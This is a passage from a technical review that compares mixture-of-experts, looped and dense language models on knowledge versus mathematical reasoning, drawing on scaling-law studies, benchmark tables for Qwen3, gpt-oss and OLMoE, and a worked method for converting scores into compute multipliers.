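The amount of computation can't be the whole explanation. The 12-layer model looped twice does the same arithmetic per token as the 24-layer model and has half as many parameters in its layers, yet it scores higher on word problems (34.3 against 29.3). Repeating the same layers must also help. Saunshi and colleagues tested this by training an ordinary 24-layer model with a penalty that pushes successive blocks of layers to resemble each other. Parameters and compute per token stayed the same and perplexity hardly changed (7.38 against 7.40), but the word-problem score rose from 29.3 to 36.4. With other block sizes it rose to between 31 and 33, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Repeating layers may make it easier for a network to learn procedures that repeat a step.

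Looping also adds depth, unlike using more experts on each token. A deeper model can build on its intermediate results more times, which may matter more for reasoning than the amount of computation.

### Storage and manipulation measured separately

In the table above, looping also improved recall, from 1.8 to 6.7 in the 4-layer model, although it added no storage. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested capacity more cleanly in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. They generated biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 invented people, each with a randomly chosen gender, birth date, university, field of study and employer. They trained small models on each biography 1,000 times and estimated how many bits the models had learned. Models looped four times and models without loops both stored about 2 bits per parameter. The recall gain in the earlier experiment therefore probably came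 from learning or retrieving facts more effectively, rather than from greater storage capacity.

A second task required little knowledge but many steps of calculation. Models had to evaluate arithmetic expressions with up to 24 operations, modulo 23, without writing intermediate steps. On the longest expressions, a 3-layer model was right 11% of the time. Looping it four times raised this to 92%, while a 12-layer model with the same compute per token reached only 35%. Looped models also needed fewer training examples to answer questions that chain three facts, such as who taught the instructor of someone's teacher. Both results support a distinction between storing facts and combining them. The 12-layer model's low score again suggests that repeating layers helps beyond the compute it adds.

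Zhu and colleagues also released two looped models, called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. They trained these on 7.7 trillion tokens with up to four loops. The smaller model scores 41% on MMLU after one loop and 67% after four. A version fine-tuned for reasoning goes from 2% to 72% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition-level science problems. These gains overstate the benefit of extra computation, because a model trained to use four loops has not finished its work after one. Extra computation also helps only if the model has been trained to use it, and running the models for more loops than they had trained for made most scores worse. The larger reasoning model fell from 76% on OlympiadBench at four loops to 39% at eight.

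Zhu and colleagues add a theorem that connects looping with the argument about width. A single looped layer can decide whether any two points in a graph of n points are connected. The number of loops it needs grows only with the logarithm of the longest distance between connected points, because each loop can join two known paths into one up to twice as long. The construction saves depth, but its width is 2n, so it still needs a vector that grows with the graph. It also relies on a simplified form of attention, and they caution that it does not by itself explain the gap they measured.

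### What looping costs in loss

Looped models look much less attractive when judged by loss. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models with one, two, four or eight passes through a shared block. They shortened the block as the number of passes rose, so that all models of the same width did almost the same computation per token. They fitted the law

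L = E + A (N_once + r^φ N_rec)^(−α) + B D^(−β),

where D is the number of training tokens, N_once counts the parameters that each token passes through once, N_rec counts those in the loop, and r is the number of passes. If φ were 1, a second pass through the same layers would lower the loss as much as a pass through new ones. If φ were 0, it would achieve nothing.

The fitted value is 0.46, so at four passes the looped parameters count for about 1.9 times their number, though they take four times as much computation. For example, a looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes matches the loss of an ordinary model with 580 million, but needs as much computation to train as an ordinary model with a billion. If all three models see the same text, the looped model's loss-matched compute multiplier is about 0.6. Schwethelm and colleagues note that in earlier comparisons at equal compute,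 looped models did worse than ordinary models on loss and stored knowledge but matched or beat them on reasoning. Someone who relied on the loss-matched multiplier would therefore undervalue looped models for reasoning, and might overvalue very sparse MoE models for it.

### More experts per token

Looping changes several things at once, and no MoE model uses it. In the Tokyo experiments, Nakamura and colleagues tested MoE models directly by varying how many experts each token uses. Among models with the same number of training tokens per total parameter, those that used more experts per token were consistently better at mathematics. Using more experts adds computation without lengthening the vector or adding layers, so this comparison is close to the one missing from the shortest-path experiment.

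They also report that the number of experts per token hardly matters when active parameters stay constant. If that holds across models of different widths, a narrow model that uses many experts per token can do as well as a wide model that uses few, and width has no special role. They cite a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, which found that using more experts per token can help MoE models combine familiar elements in new ways. That study did not find that reasoning got worse as sparsity rose.

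But sending each token to 16 experts instead of 2 also means that each expert learns from eight times as many tokens. The improvement in mathematics could come from each expert's extra training as much as from the extra computation on each token.

### Too little text for each expert

An expert learns only from the tokens that the router sends to it. In the Tokyo models with 2 of 8 experts in use, an average expert receives about 31 billion of the 125 billion training tokens. With 2 of 256 experts in use, it receives just under 1 billion.

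This need not hurt recall, since a fact only has to reach the expert that will store it. But it may make procedures harder to learn. If tokens from percentage problems go to 40 experts, each may have to learn its part of the method from a small share of the examples. Nobody has shown that this happens inside these models, but Nakamura and colleagues explain their results similarly, arguing that sparsity leaves each expert with too little data.

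The main evidence is that mathematics scores peaked at about 20 tokens per total parameter, while recall kept improving as the ratio fell. The peak matches the rule of thumb for dense models, which makes 20 look like a general law.

The experiment can't establish an optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters. All the main models trained on 125 billion tokens, so the ratio varied only with total size, and a peak at 20 tokens per parameter is also a peak at about 6 billion total parameters. The scores would look the same if models of that size had too little active computation to benefit from more storage. High ratios also aren't harmful in themselves. In the run with a trillion tokens, the ratio went from just under 20 to well over 100, and mathematics scores still rose. Among the main models, the low scores at ratios above the peak come from small models.

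In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts and colleagues (2025) looked for the split of a compute budget between model size and amount of text that gives the lowest loss on a dataset for one skill, rather than the lowest general loss. They compared questions about facts with code. According to Nakamura and colleagues, the best split for factual questions uses a larger model and less text than the best split for code.

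That comparison does not depend on experts, so the division between recall and reasoning may partly be a general effect of size and data. But the analogy with MoE models is imperfect. At a fixed budget, a larger dense model has to train on less text, which hurts skills that depend on data. Adding experts does not reduce the amount of text the model as a whole trains on. If this account is right, code and mathematics should stop improving as experts are added, as mathematics did for Jelassi and colleagues. Explaining why mathematics got worse in the sparsest Tokyo models also requires assuming that dividing the text among experts does damage.

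### Would more text close the gap?

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that greater sparsity still helps when data is abundant, but they did not test this by training a series of increasingly sparse models on more text. The Ant Group team's large comparison is mildly encouraging. Its MoE model trained on 57 tokens per total parameter and performed about as well as the dense model on benchmarks, though an average over many benchmarks can hide a weakness in one ability.

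Repeating the Tokyo series on a trillion tokens, with eight times as much mathematics as before, would help distinguish between the explanations. If tokens per parameter set the limit, the best total size for mathematics should rise from about 6 billion parameters to about 50 billion, even with the same number of active parameters. If computation per token sets the limit, all the models would improve, but the best total size would stay near 6 billion until each token used more experts or wider ones.

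## Does the gap survive longer reasoning, reinforcement learning and large scale?

Most of the evidence so far comes from small models that researchers tested straight after pretraining. Developers of leading reasoning models also use reinforcement learning to reward correct solutions, and they let the model write thousands of words of working before it answers. Many of these models are very sparse and very good at mathematics. This later training may repair the weakness that Nakamura and colleagues found in their sparsest models, or the weakness may only affect models trained on too little text. The released models may also still have the weakness, in which case they would be even better at mathematics if they were denser.

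### Writing out more steps

A model does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each token, but it can do more on a problem by writing out its working, called a chain of thought. Each extra token takes another pass through the network, which can use the results of earlier passes. A pass takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so the earlier example, with 1 billion active parameters out of 7 billion, could write seven tokens with the arithmetic that a dense model of the same total size uses for one. This estimate omits part of the arithmetic for attention, which grows as the text gets longer. If sparse models reason worse because they compute too little on each token, longer working should help them more than it helps dense models.

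Abnar and colleagues tested this idea because they had found a small deficit on reading comprehension. They tested released Qwen1.5 models on GSM8K, with ten solved examples in the prompt. Several of the models were dense, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and one was an MoE model. Instructing the models to write longer or shorter answers didn't control the length well, but the models did imitate the length of the examples. The researchers therefore had Llama 3.1 70B rewrite the example solutions at target lengths of 5 to 100 words. The correlation between example length and answer length was 0.88.

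Accuracy rose roughly linearly with answer length. As the average answer grew to about 70 words, accuracy rose from 20% to 70% for the largest dense model and from 1% to 5% for the smallest, or about 0.7 and 0.06 points per word. The MoE model gained more per word than the dense models' trend predicts for its number of active parameters. Abnar and colleagues conclude that MoE models benefit more from extra computation at inference (when the model is in use) than dense models of the same active size.

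The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from one MoE model and one benchmark. The comparison also favours the MoE model. The more capable dense models gained more per word, and an MoE model is usually more capable than a dense model with the same active parameters. It should therefore gain more per word even if sparsity has no special connection with longer reasoning. Testing whether longer reasoning closes the gap would require comparing models with equal pretraining loss. The test also used arithmetic word problems, while the deficit that prompted it was on questions about a passage.

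The number of tokens is also only a loose measure of useful computation, so two models that write the same number may do quite different amounts of useful work. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, identified experts that MoE reasoning models tend to use for particular kinds of step, such as planning or checking earlier work. They changed the router's scores to suppress or favour some of these experts. In four open models on four benchmarks, this shortened the output by a median of 30.4%, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.5 percentage points. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, three of the four models improved by 2 to 3 points. Much of the original output was repeated checking of answers that were already correct.

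### Voting over many answers

Nakamura and colleagues instead used extra computation to have their models answer each GSM8K problem 128 times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and scored the most frequent answer. Each attempt could use up to 1,024 tokens. The prompt contained no solved examples, because including them made the scores of models with few experts unstable.

Voting raised the scores, but accuracy still rose and then fell as the number of experts grew. The decline also appeared in single answers at every level of randomness tested.

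With more than 128 attempts, the decline gradually eased in models that used eight experts per token but became steeper in models that used two. Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent pattern across all their models.

The way voting works may explain why it can have opposite effects. Suppose a model gives only two different answers to a problem. If 60% of its attempts are right, a vote over 128 attempts gives the right answer about 99% of the time. If 40% are right, the vote succeeds only about 1% of the time. With many attempts, the model's score approaches the share of problems on which its most frequent answer is correct.

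Voting helps a sparser model catch up with a denser one if the sparser model gives the right answer less often than the denser model does, but still more often than any single wrong answer. If a wrong answer is the most frequent, voting makes the sparser model fall further behind. Catching up may be more common among models that use eight experts per token, and falling behind among those that use two, but the published results don't include the answer frequencies needed to check this.

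Nakamura and colleagues also tried increasing the number of experts per token at inference. Their model had a width of 2,048 and 128 experts per layer, and was trained with two experts per token. Using four sometimes improved single answers, but two worked best with voting. The experts were trained only in pairs, and adding a third or fourth changes the mixture that the next layer receives. The looped models had a similar limit when they ran for more loops than in training.

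These results don't contradict those of Abnar and colleagues, who compared how much a dense and a sparse design gained from extra computation, while Nakamura and colleagues ranked sparse designs by their final scores. Suppose, with invented figures, that extra computation raises a small dense model's score from 10% to 20%, that of an MoE model with 16 experts from 30% to 50%, and that of an MoE model with 128 experts from 27% to 47%. Both MoE models gain twice as much as the dense one, but the model with 128 experts is still 3 points behind the one with 16.

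The extra computation also took different forms. A model can build on its intermediate results within a longer solution, but not across 128 separate attempts. Longer solutions could therefore help the sparsest Tokyo models in a way that voting did not. Repeating the length-controlled test on those models would show whether they do.

### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

Unlike voting, reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, so it could change how the model approaches problems. Nakamura and colleagues used a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program scores them. Training then makes solutions that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

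They trained their models on the GSM8K training problems for 15 passes, or 105 steps, with five solutions per problem and up to 1,024 tokens per solution. GSM8K scores improved, but the models with the most experts still did worse than less sparse ones. To check whether the choice of training problems was responsible, they repeated the training on competition problems from MATH 500 and tested on GSM8K again, where the models with the most experts still did worse.

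Nakamura and colleagues based their settings on *Echo Chamber* (2025), by Rosie Zhao and colleagues, which argues that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours the model learned in pretraining. If so, models should rank in largely the same order after reinforcement learning as they did after pretraining.

The claim that reinforcement learning preserves the decline is less secure than the pretraining result. When Nakamura and colleagues pretrained models without the GSM8K-related sources, the decline remained under voting, but the trends changed somewhat after reinforcement learning. The researchers do not explain this change and leave it for future work. The scoring program may be part of the reason. It was designed for solutions in the style of two synthetic collections, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct-1, and the removed sources included text from both. Models that had never seen these styles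 may have spent part of their training learning the format.

The runs also differ from the training that produces leading reasoning models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes the training of Qwen3, a family of open models from China. The largest model first learned from examples of long worked solutions. It then went through 170 steps of reinforcement learning on about 4,000 difficult problems, with many attempts at each, and its score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 70.1% to 85.1%. That is not many more steps than in the Tokyo runs, so the more important differences are probably the stronger starting model, the harder problems and the length of the solutions. In the Qwen Team's tests of long reasoning, the output limit was at least 32,768 tokens.

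A limit of 1,024 tokens is long enough for an ordinary GSM8K solution. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested a dense 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model under different limits. The model scored 52% at 256 tokens, which cut off most of its answers, and 93% at 1,024, which cut off almost none. The limit in the Tokyo runs therefore probably didn't cut off correct solutions. But it did stop the models from learning to explore several approaches at length, which is much of what reinforcement learning adds in current reasoning models.

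### How sparse are released models?

Publicly released models have had far more training, and several are sparser than most of the models in the experiments. The table gives sizes in billions of parameters. The figures for Qwen3 come from the Qwen Team, and those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick come from its comparison tables. The gpt-oss figures come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Nguyen and Trinh's *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), a study of open models on visual puzzles, gives the figures for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the newest model in the table.

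| Model | Total | Active | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 | 22 | 9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 | 3.6 | 17% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 | 5.1 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 402 | 17 | 4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 | 6 | 5% |

Both Qwen3 models use 8 of 128 experts for each token, a sparsity of 93.8%. The larger gpt-oss model uses 4 of 128, or 96.9%. In the Tokyo experiments, models that were this sparse and had many active parameters could already be worse at mathematics than denser ones.

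But the released models were trained on much more text. Every Qwen3 model was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, which is about 1,200 tokens per total parameter for the smaller MoE model and 150 for the larger. In the Tokyo experiments, mathematics scores peaked at about 20 tokens per parameter. OpenAI says only that it trained the gpt-oss models on trillions of tokens, but 2.3 trillion would give the larger one 20 tokens per parameter. Strong mathematics in these models is therefore consistent with the Tokyo result and with the expectation of Nakamura and colleagues that more text would raise the best level of sparsity.

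A large token count can be misleading if much of the text is repeated. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that MoE models overfit repeated text more than dense models with the same active parameters, and that the problem grows with sparsity. Dense models with 80 million parameters could train on the same text more than eight times with little harm. The MoE models' performance began to drop at four repetitions and was much worse than that of the dense models after 32. Strong regularisation that hides part of the data during training reversed this, and the MoE models then did better than the dense ones even after more than 64 repetitions. The Tokyo models for code had trained on their Python data four times, so repetition may have contributed to their decline. It could also become a problem for large sparse models as developers run out of new text.

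### Dense and sparse members of the Qwen3 family

Qwen3 allows a closer comparison than most model families because its dense and MoE models were pretrained on the same data. The Qwen Team also used scaling laws to choose the learning rate and batch size separately for each model, so an unsuitable learning rate is less likely to have put the MoE models at a disadvantage, as might have happened in the Tokyo experiments.

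The table gives scores for the base models, before post-training (the further training that produces the finished model). SuperGPQA is a large set of graduate-level questions. EvalPlus combines HumanEval, MBPP and their stricter versions. MultiPL-E tests programming in eight languages, and CRUX-O tests whether a model can predict the output of a short program. MATH is the Hendrycks-MATH benchmark from earlier sections.

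| Benchmark | 4B dense | 8B dense | 14B dense | 30B-A3B MoE | 32B dense | 235B-A22B MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.0 | 76.9 | 81.1 | 81.4 | 83.6 | 87.8 |
| SuperGPQA | 28.4 | 31.6 | 34.3 | 35.7 | 39.8 | 44.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.8 | 89.8 | 92.5 | 91.8 | 93.4 | 94.4 |
| MATH | 54.1 | 60.8 | 62.0 | 59.0 | 61.6 | 71.8 |
| EvalPlus | 63.5 | 67.7 | 72.2 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 77.6 |
| MultiPL-E | 53.1 | 58.8 | 61.7 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 65.9 |
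| CRUX-O | 55.0 | 62.0 | 68.6 | 67.2 | 72.5 | 79.0 |

The smaller MoE model, with 3 billion active parameters, is closest in training compute to the dense 4-billion-parameter model. It scores higher on every test, by 7 points on SuperGPQA, 5 on MATH and 12 on CRUX-O. So at large scale and roughly equal compute, using experts improved both knowledge and reasoning.

Overall, though, the smaller MoE model performs most like the dense model with 14 billion parameters, which took nearly five times as much compute. A faint version of the gap appears between these two models, with the MoE model slightly ahead on both knowledge tests and slightly behind on GSM8K, MATH, EvalPlus and CRUX-O. Its 3-point deficit on MATH is about three times the standard error, but its deficits on GSM8K and EvalPlus are small enough to be chance. The code results are mixed, because the MoE model leads by nearly 5 points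 on MultiPL-E. The Qwen Team doesn't report pretraining losses for these models, so we can't tell from the table whether the 14-billion-parameter model is the right match for a comparison at equal loss.

The MATH deficit can look larger than it is if you measure it by the size of the dense model with the same score. The dense models' scores barely change between 8 and 32 billion parameters, and the 32-billion model scores slightly lower than the 14-billion one, so a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in size. The MoE model's score lies between those of the 4- and 8-billion models, which makes it look further behind the 14-billion model than it is.

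The larger pair shows no sign of a reasoning deficit. The 235-billion-parameter MoE model has 22 billion active parameters, so it took about a third less compute to train than the dense 32-billion model. It scores higher on six of the seven tests, leading by 10 points on MATH and 6 on CRUX-O. Mathematics and code prediction therefore kept improving when Qwen's developers built a much larger sparse model.

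The experts may not account for all of this. The 235-billion-parameter MoE model has 94 layers, compared with 64 in the dense 32-billion model, and the smaller MoE model has 48, compared with 40 in the dense 14-billion model. The extra depth may itself help reasoning, as results from the looped models suggest. The Qwen Team may have used some of the compute saved by sparsity to make the networks deeper. The table therefore compares whole designs and doesn't isolate the effect of adding experts.

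### After post-training

The next table gives the same models' scores after post-training, when they write long reasoning before answering. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles.

| Benchmark | 14B dense | 30B-A3B MoE | 32B dense | 235B-A22B MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
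| MMLU-Redux | 88.6 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 92.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 64.0 | 65.8 | 68.4 | 71.1 |
| MATH-500 | 96.8 | 98.0 | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.4 | 70.9 | 72.9 | 81.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 63.5 | 62.6 | 65.7 | 70.7 |
| ZebraLogic | 88.5 | 89.5 | 88.8 | 80.3 |

The smaller MoE model's slight deficit in mathematics has disappeared. But the Qwen Team trained both it and the dense 14-billion-parameter model to reason mainly through distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger teacher. The teachers here were the 32- and 235-billion-parameter models. Two students that imitate the same teachers will tend to get similar scores, even if one design would learn reasoning from scratch more easily than the other. The result does show that a model with 3 billion active parameters can reason well in the teachers' style, which would be surprising if computation per token were a severe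 limit.

The two largest models are a better test, because the Qwen Team put both through the full post-training process and didn't use distillation. The MoE model is ahead on everything except ZebraLogic, where it is 8.5 points behind. Sparsity probably doesn't explain that exception, because the smaller MoE model has the highest ZebraLogic score of the four.

Both models can also answer without long reasoning, so their scores with and without it can be compared to check whether MoE models gain more from it. On AIME 2024, reasoning raised the MoE model's score from 40.1% to 85.7% and the dense model's from 31.0% to 81.4%, so the dense model gained about 5 points more. On AIME 2025, the MoE model gained 4 points more. LiveCodeBench scores rose by 35 and 34 points. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a difference of 4 or 5 points is little more than one problem. The two designs seem to benefit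 about equally. This is mildly favourable to the MoE model, which has fewer active parameters, but it is not evidence that longer reasoning closes a gap between them.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss models

The gpt-oss models look like a counterexample to the pattern. OpenAI describes both models as particularly strong at mathematics and says the smaller one falls behind on tests that depend more on knowledge. If experts help recall more than reasoning, very sparse models like these should know a lot and be relatively weak at mathematics.

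OpenAI attributes the models' mathematics results to long chains of thought. On AIME, the smaller model writes more than 20,000 tokens per problem on average. At two operations per active parameter per token, that comes to about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations. With the same number of operations, a dense model of the same total size could write only about 3,500 tokens, again ignoring the growing computation for attention. A sparse model can thus make up for its limited computation per token by writing more tokens, but it can't recover facts it never stored, such as a date. Both models were also trained with reinforcement learning on problems from mathematics, science and code.

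The smaller model's weakness in knowledge is less surprising given its total size. Recall depends mainly on total parameters, and a model with 21 billion is small by current standards, however sparse it is. OpenAI also gives the model's size as the reason for its lower GPQA score.

The larger model has 5.6 times as many total parameters as the smaller one but only 1.4 times as many active ones, so the two differ mainly in storage. OpenAI tested both at three levels of reasoning effort, which control how long they reason. The table shows results without tools at the lowest and highest levels. Codeforces results are programming contest ratings, and HealthBench tests answers in conversations about health.

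| Benchmark | 20b, low | 120b, low | 20b, high | 120b, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 37.1 | 50.4 | 91.7 | 92.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1366 | 1595 | 2230 | 2463 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.8 | 67.1 | 71.5 | 80.1 |
| MMLU | 80.4 | 85.9 | 85.3 | 90.0 |
| HealthBench | 40.4 | 53.0 | 42.5 | 57.6 |

The larger model leads by 13 points on AIME at low reasoning effort, but by less than one point at high effort. Across effort levels, its lead stays between 8 and 11 points on GPQA and around 5 on MMLU, and it grows with effort on HealthBench. You would expect this pattern if extra storage mostly adds knowledge and longer reasoning can make up for much of what the smaller model lacks in mathematics.

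On Codeforces, however, the larger model leads by about 230 rating points at both levels, so longer reasoning did not narrow the gap on a hard reasoning task. The AIME scores may have converged simply because both models are near the maximum.

The models also didn't have equal training. The larger one took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours and the smaller one just over a tenth as many. The difference in active parameters accounts for a factor of only 1.4. The overhead of running a larger model across more chips may explain some of the rest, but the larger model probably also trained on several times as much text. Its better knowledge scores could come from that text as well as from its extra storage capacity.

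These models don't show that sparsity is harmless to reasoning, either, because OpenAI hasn't released a dense counterpart to compare them with. A dense model with the same pretraining loss and post-training might do better on difficult mathematics. The sparse models score above 90% on AIME, so a harder test would be needed to detect the difference.

### Missing twins and different post-training

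Post-training can affect reasoning scores much more than the differences between sparse and dense base models. The most reliable reasoning deficit among the Qwen3 base models was 3 points. After post-training, the smaller gpt-oss model, which is sparse, scores 91.7% on AIME 2025, while the dense Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters scores 72.9%. The sparse model leads by 19 points although it uses about a ninth as many parameters on each token. The companies used different data and different reinforcement learning, so this lead can't be attributed to the mixture-of-experts design.

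Test conditions vary as well. Verma scored one fixed set of GSM8K answers with three rules for finding the final number, and accuracy ranged from 55% to 90%. Such differences in testing can also affect comparisons between scores that different companies report. Verma argues that comparing two released models can show which performs better in practice, but that tracing the difference to one part of the design requires versions that differ only in that part.

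The ideal comparison would be between a dense and an MoE model with the same data, number of layers, training compute and post-training, with pretraining losses reported for both. No developer has published such a pair at the scale of leading models. Training the dense model would be expensive, and a company that already believes MoE models are cheaper has little reason to do it. The largest Qwen3 models are the closest substitute here, although they differ in depth, total size and compute.

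Released models still show that high sparsity does not set a low ceiling on reasoning, because some use only a few percent of their parameters on each token and are excellent at competition mathematics. The Qwen3 comparison shows that a sparse model can be better at mathematics than a dense model from the same family that took more compute to train. Neither finding rules out that sparse models reason modestly worse than dense models with the same loss.

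### A newer pair on puzzles

A newer comparison within the Qwen family uses ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Stored facts help little with these puzzles, so they come closer to testing pure reasoning than most benchmarks do. Nguyen and Trinh worked under a contest's limits of four modest GPUs and twelve hours. On 120 hidden tasks, their best score with the dense Qwen3.8-27B was 44.03%. They reached 56.67% with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which uses less than a quarter as many parameters per token.

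The comparison used different procedures for the two models, including different tools for checking programs, and had too few repeated runs to estimate how much the scores vary by chance. It therefore doesn't isolate the effect of experts. But the twelve-hour time limit alone doesn't explain the dense model's lower score, because the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, measured the original dense model without that limit and found a similar 42.4%.

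The MoE model's experts took up so much memory that little was left for the text of the solutions in progress, which limited how many the model could work on at once. Nguyen and Trinh reduced the number of experts per layer from 512 to 384 and then to 296, choosing which to keep partly by how often the router used them on similar puzzles. Together with more compact storage and a larger share of memory for the text, this raised the number of tokens the chips could hold from 0.55 million to 1.96 million.

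The model scored best with more than 40% of its experts removed, so it evidently didn't need all its stored parameters for these puzzles. The choice of experts still mattered, since selecting them by frequency of use alone lowered accuracy. On a machine with limited memory, stored parameters and long reasoning take up the same space, so removing experts that hold knowledge irrelevant to the task can leave the model more room to reason.

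## How much effective compute do experts add on each yardstick?

A forecaster has to convert any of these scores into compute before using them. The conversion compares an MoE model with a series of dense models on one yardstick. In the cases with enough data, the compute multipliers for a single MoE design differ by a factor of three or four between yardsticks. Some of that spread is noise, because the conversion magnifies small errors in the scores.

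### From a score to a multiplier

Call the yardstick Y. It can be pretraining loss, accuracy on a benchmark or anything else that improves with compute. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train dense models with different amounts of compute and fit a curve D_Y(C), which gives the dense score on Y after C FLOPs.
2. Find the compute at which this curve reaches the MoE model's score, s_Y. That is the effective compute, E_Y = D_Y⁻¹(s_Y).
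3. Divide by the compute the MoE model actually took: M_Y = E_Y / C_MoE.

Artetxe and colleagues skip the fitted curve and interpolate between the two dense models whose scores lie just below and just above the MoE model's. If those models have scores t_lo and t_hi and took c_lo and c_hi FLOPs, then

log E_Y = log c_lo + r (log c_hi − log c_lo), with r = (s_Y − t_lo) / (t_hi − t_lo).

They interpolate the logarithm of compute because scores tend to rise by similar amounts each time compute doubles.

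The following figures are invented. Five dense models take between 1 and 16 × 10²¹ FLOPs to train:

| Dense training compute (10²¹ FLOPs) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.40 | 2.32 | 2.25 | 2.19 | 2.14 |
| Trivia | 20% | 26% | 32% | 38% | 44% |
| Mathematics | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |

An MoE model trained with 10²¹ FLOPs has a loss of 2.25, answers 38% of the trivia questions and solves 12.9% of the mathematics problems. Its loss equals that of the dense model trained with 4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so its multiplier on loss is 4. Its multiplier on trivia is 8. Its mathematics score lies 58% of the way from the dense model's 10% at 10²¹ FLOPs to 15% at 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, which gives a multiplier of 2^0.58, or 1.5.

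The conversion magnifies errors in the score. If the dense score rises by b points per doubling of compute, an error of δ points changes the multiplier by a factor of 2^(δ/b). A one-point error therefore shifts the trivia multiplier by 12% and the mathematics multiplier by 15%, which is harmless. But if the mathematics test were so hard that dense models gained only one point per doubling, a two-point error would change the multiplier by a factor of four, and a true value of 1.5 could be measured as anything from 0.4 to 6. The same problem occurs on an easy test when all the models score in the nineties.

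Loss has an advantage here because it varied by only about 0.002 between random seeds in Wael's small models, and even an error of 0.01 would shift the multiplier in the invented table by only about a tenth.

### Meta's speed-ups from 2021

Artetxe and colleagues, at Meta, published separate compute multipliers for several yardsticks years before the current argument. Their models are old, and the exact multipliers matter less than how much they differ between yardsticks.

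On held-out text from the same sources as the training data, the MoE models matched dense ones with 8 to 16 times less compute. On the Pile, which comes from other sources, they needed only two to four times less. On average task accuracy, the saving was about fourfold for smaller models and fell to about twofold for the largest. The first two figures both come from matching models on how well they predict text, but they differ by a factor of about four because the text differs, so "loss-matched" is ambiguous unless the text is specified.

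The multiplier also varies by task. Interpolating between the dense models' published scores gives the MoE model with 207 billion total parameters a multiplier of about 4 on HellaSwag and 1.4 on WinoGrande. The WinoGrande multiplier is rough because the test has fewer than 1,300 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.4 points. On DM Mathematics, a set of computer-generated problems in the Pile, MoE and dense models with similar compute performed almost equally well. Experts may help little with mathematics, but a simpler explanation is also consistent with the result, since these MoE models gained least on text unlike their training data.

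Later papers have tended to quote one range for the Meta result. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) gives it as two to four times less compute, which leaves out the much larger saving on familiar text. It also lists a 2.6-fold saving for a model called MoMa, a fourfold saving for Snowflake's Arctic (whose dense and MoE versions had very different configurations), and a two- to sevenfold speed-up for the Switch models. These figures come from different yardsticks and dense baselines, so comparing them doesn't show which design saves most.

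### Two controlled pairs

OLMoE, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI and its partners, has 6.9 billion total parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active, and uses 8 of 64 experts per token. These numbers almost exactly match the running example in earlier sections. Before the main training run, Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model of this design and a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters on 130 billion tokens each. The two had the same configuration apart from the experts.

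The MoE model reached the dense model's final performance after about a third of the tokens. Both models use the same amount of compute per token, so the multiplier is about 3. This is between the estimates for this design from the Ant Group's scaling law (2 to 3) and Apple's (about 4).

This multiplier could be too high or too low. The dense model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, and a larger dense model trained on less text might have reached the same loss with less compute, which would lower the multiplier. But the MoE model's result comes from partway through its run, and models usually improve as the learning rate falls towards the end. An MoE run planned to stop at 43 billion tokens might have done better, which would raise the multiplier.

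The published curves for this pair of models cover training loss, loss on separate web text, and HellaSwag. The compute saving is similar on all three. This is only weak evidence that the saving would be similar on other benchmarks, because HellaSwag followed loss in every study that used it. There are no published curves for the pair on trivia or mathematics, where a difference would be most likely.

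Scores from the finished OLMoE model, which trained on 5.1 trillion tokens, are an imperfect way to fill the gap. The table compares OLMoE with two dense models from the same institute. The last row gives scores after fine-tuning on instructions and worked answers.

| Benchmark | OLMo-1B, dense | OLMoE, 1.3B active | OLMo-7B, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 32.1 | 54.1 | 54.9 |
| HellaSwag | 67.5 | 80.0 | 80.5 |
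| GSM8K | 7.0 | 3.0 | 32.5 |
| GSM8K after fine-tuning | 12.5 | 40.5 | 25.0 |

The table is not a sound basis for computing a multiplier, because the three models had different training data, and for GSM8K that mattered more than the design. The MoE model roughly matches a dense model with five times its active parameters on knowledge, but it is worse at arithmetic than a dense model of its own active size. After fine-tuning, shown in the last row, it is far ahead of both dense models on GSM8K. Muennighoff and colleagues attribute the large gain to added mathematical data, since the pretraining text contained relatively little.

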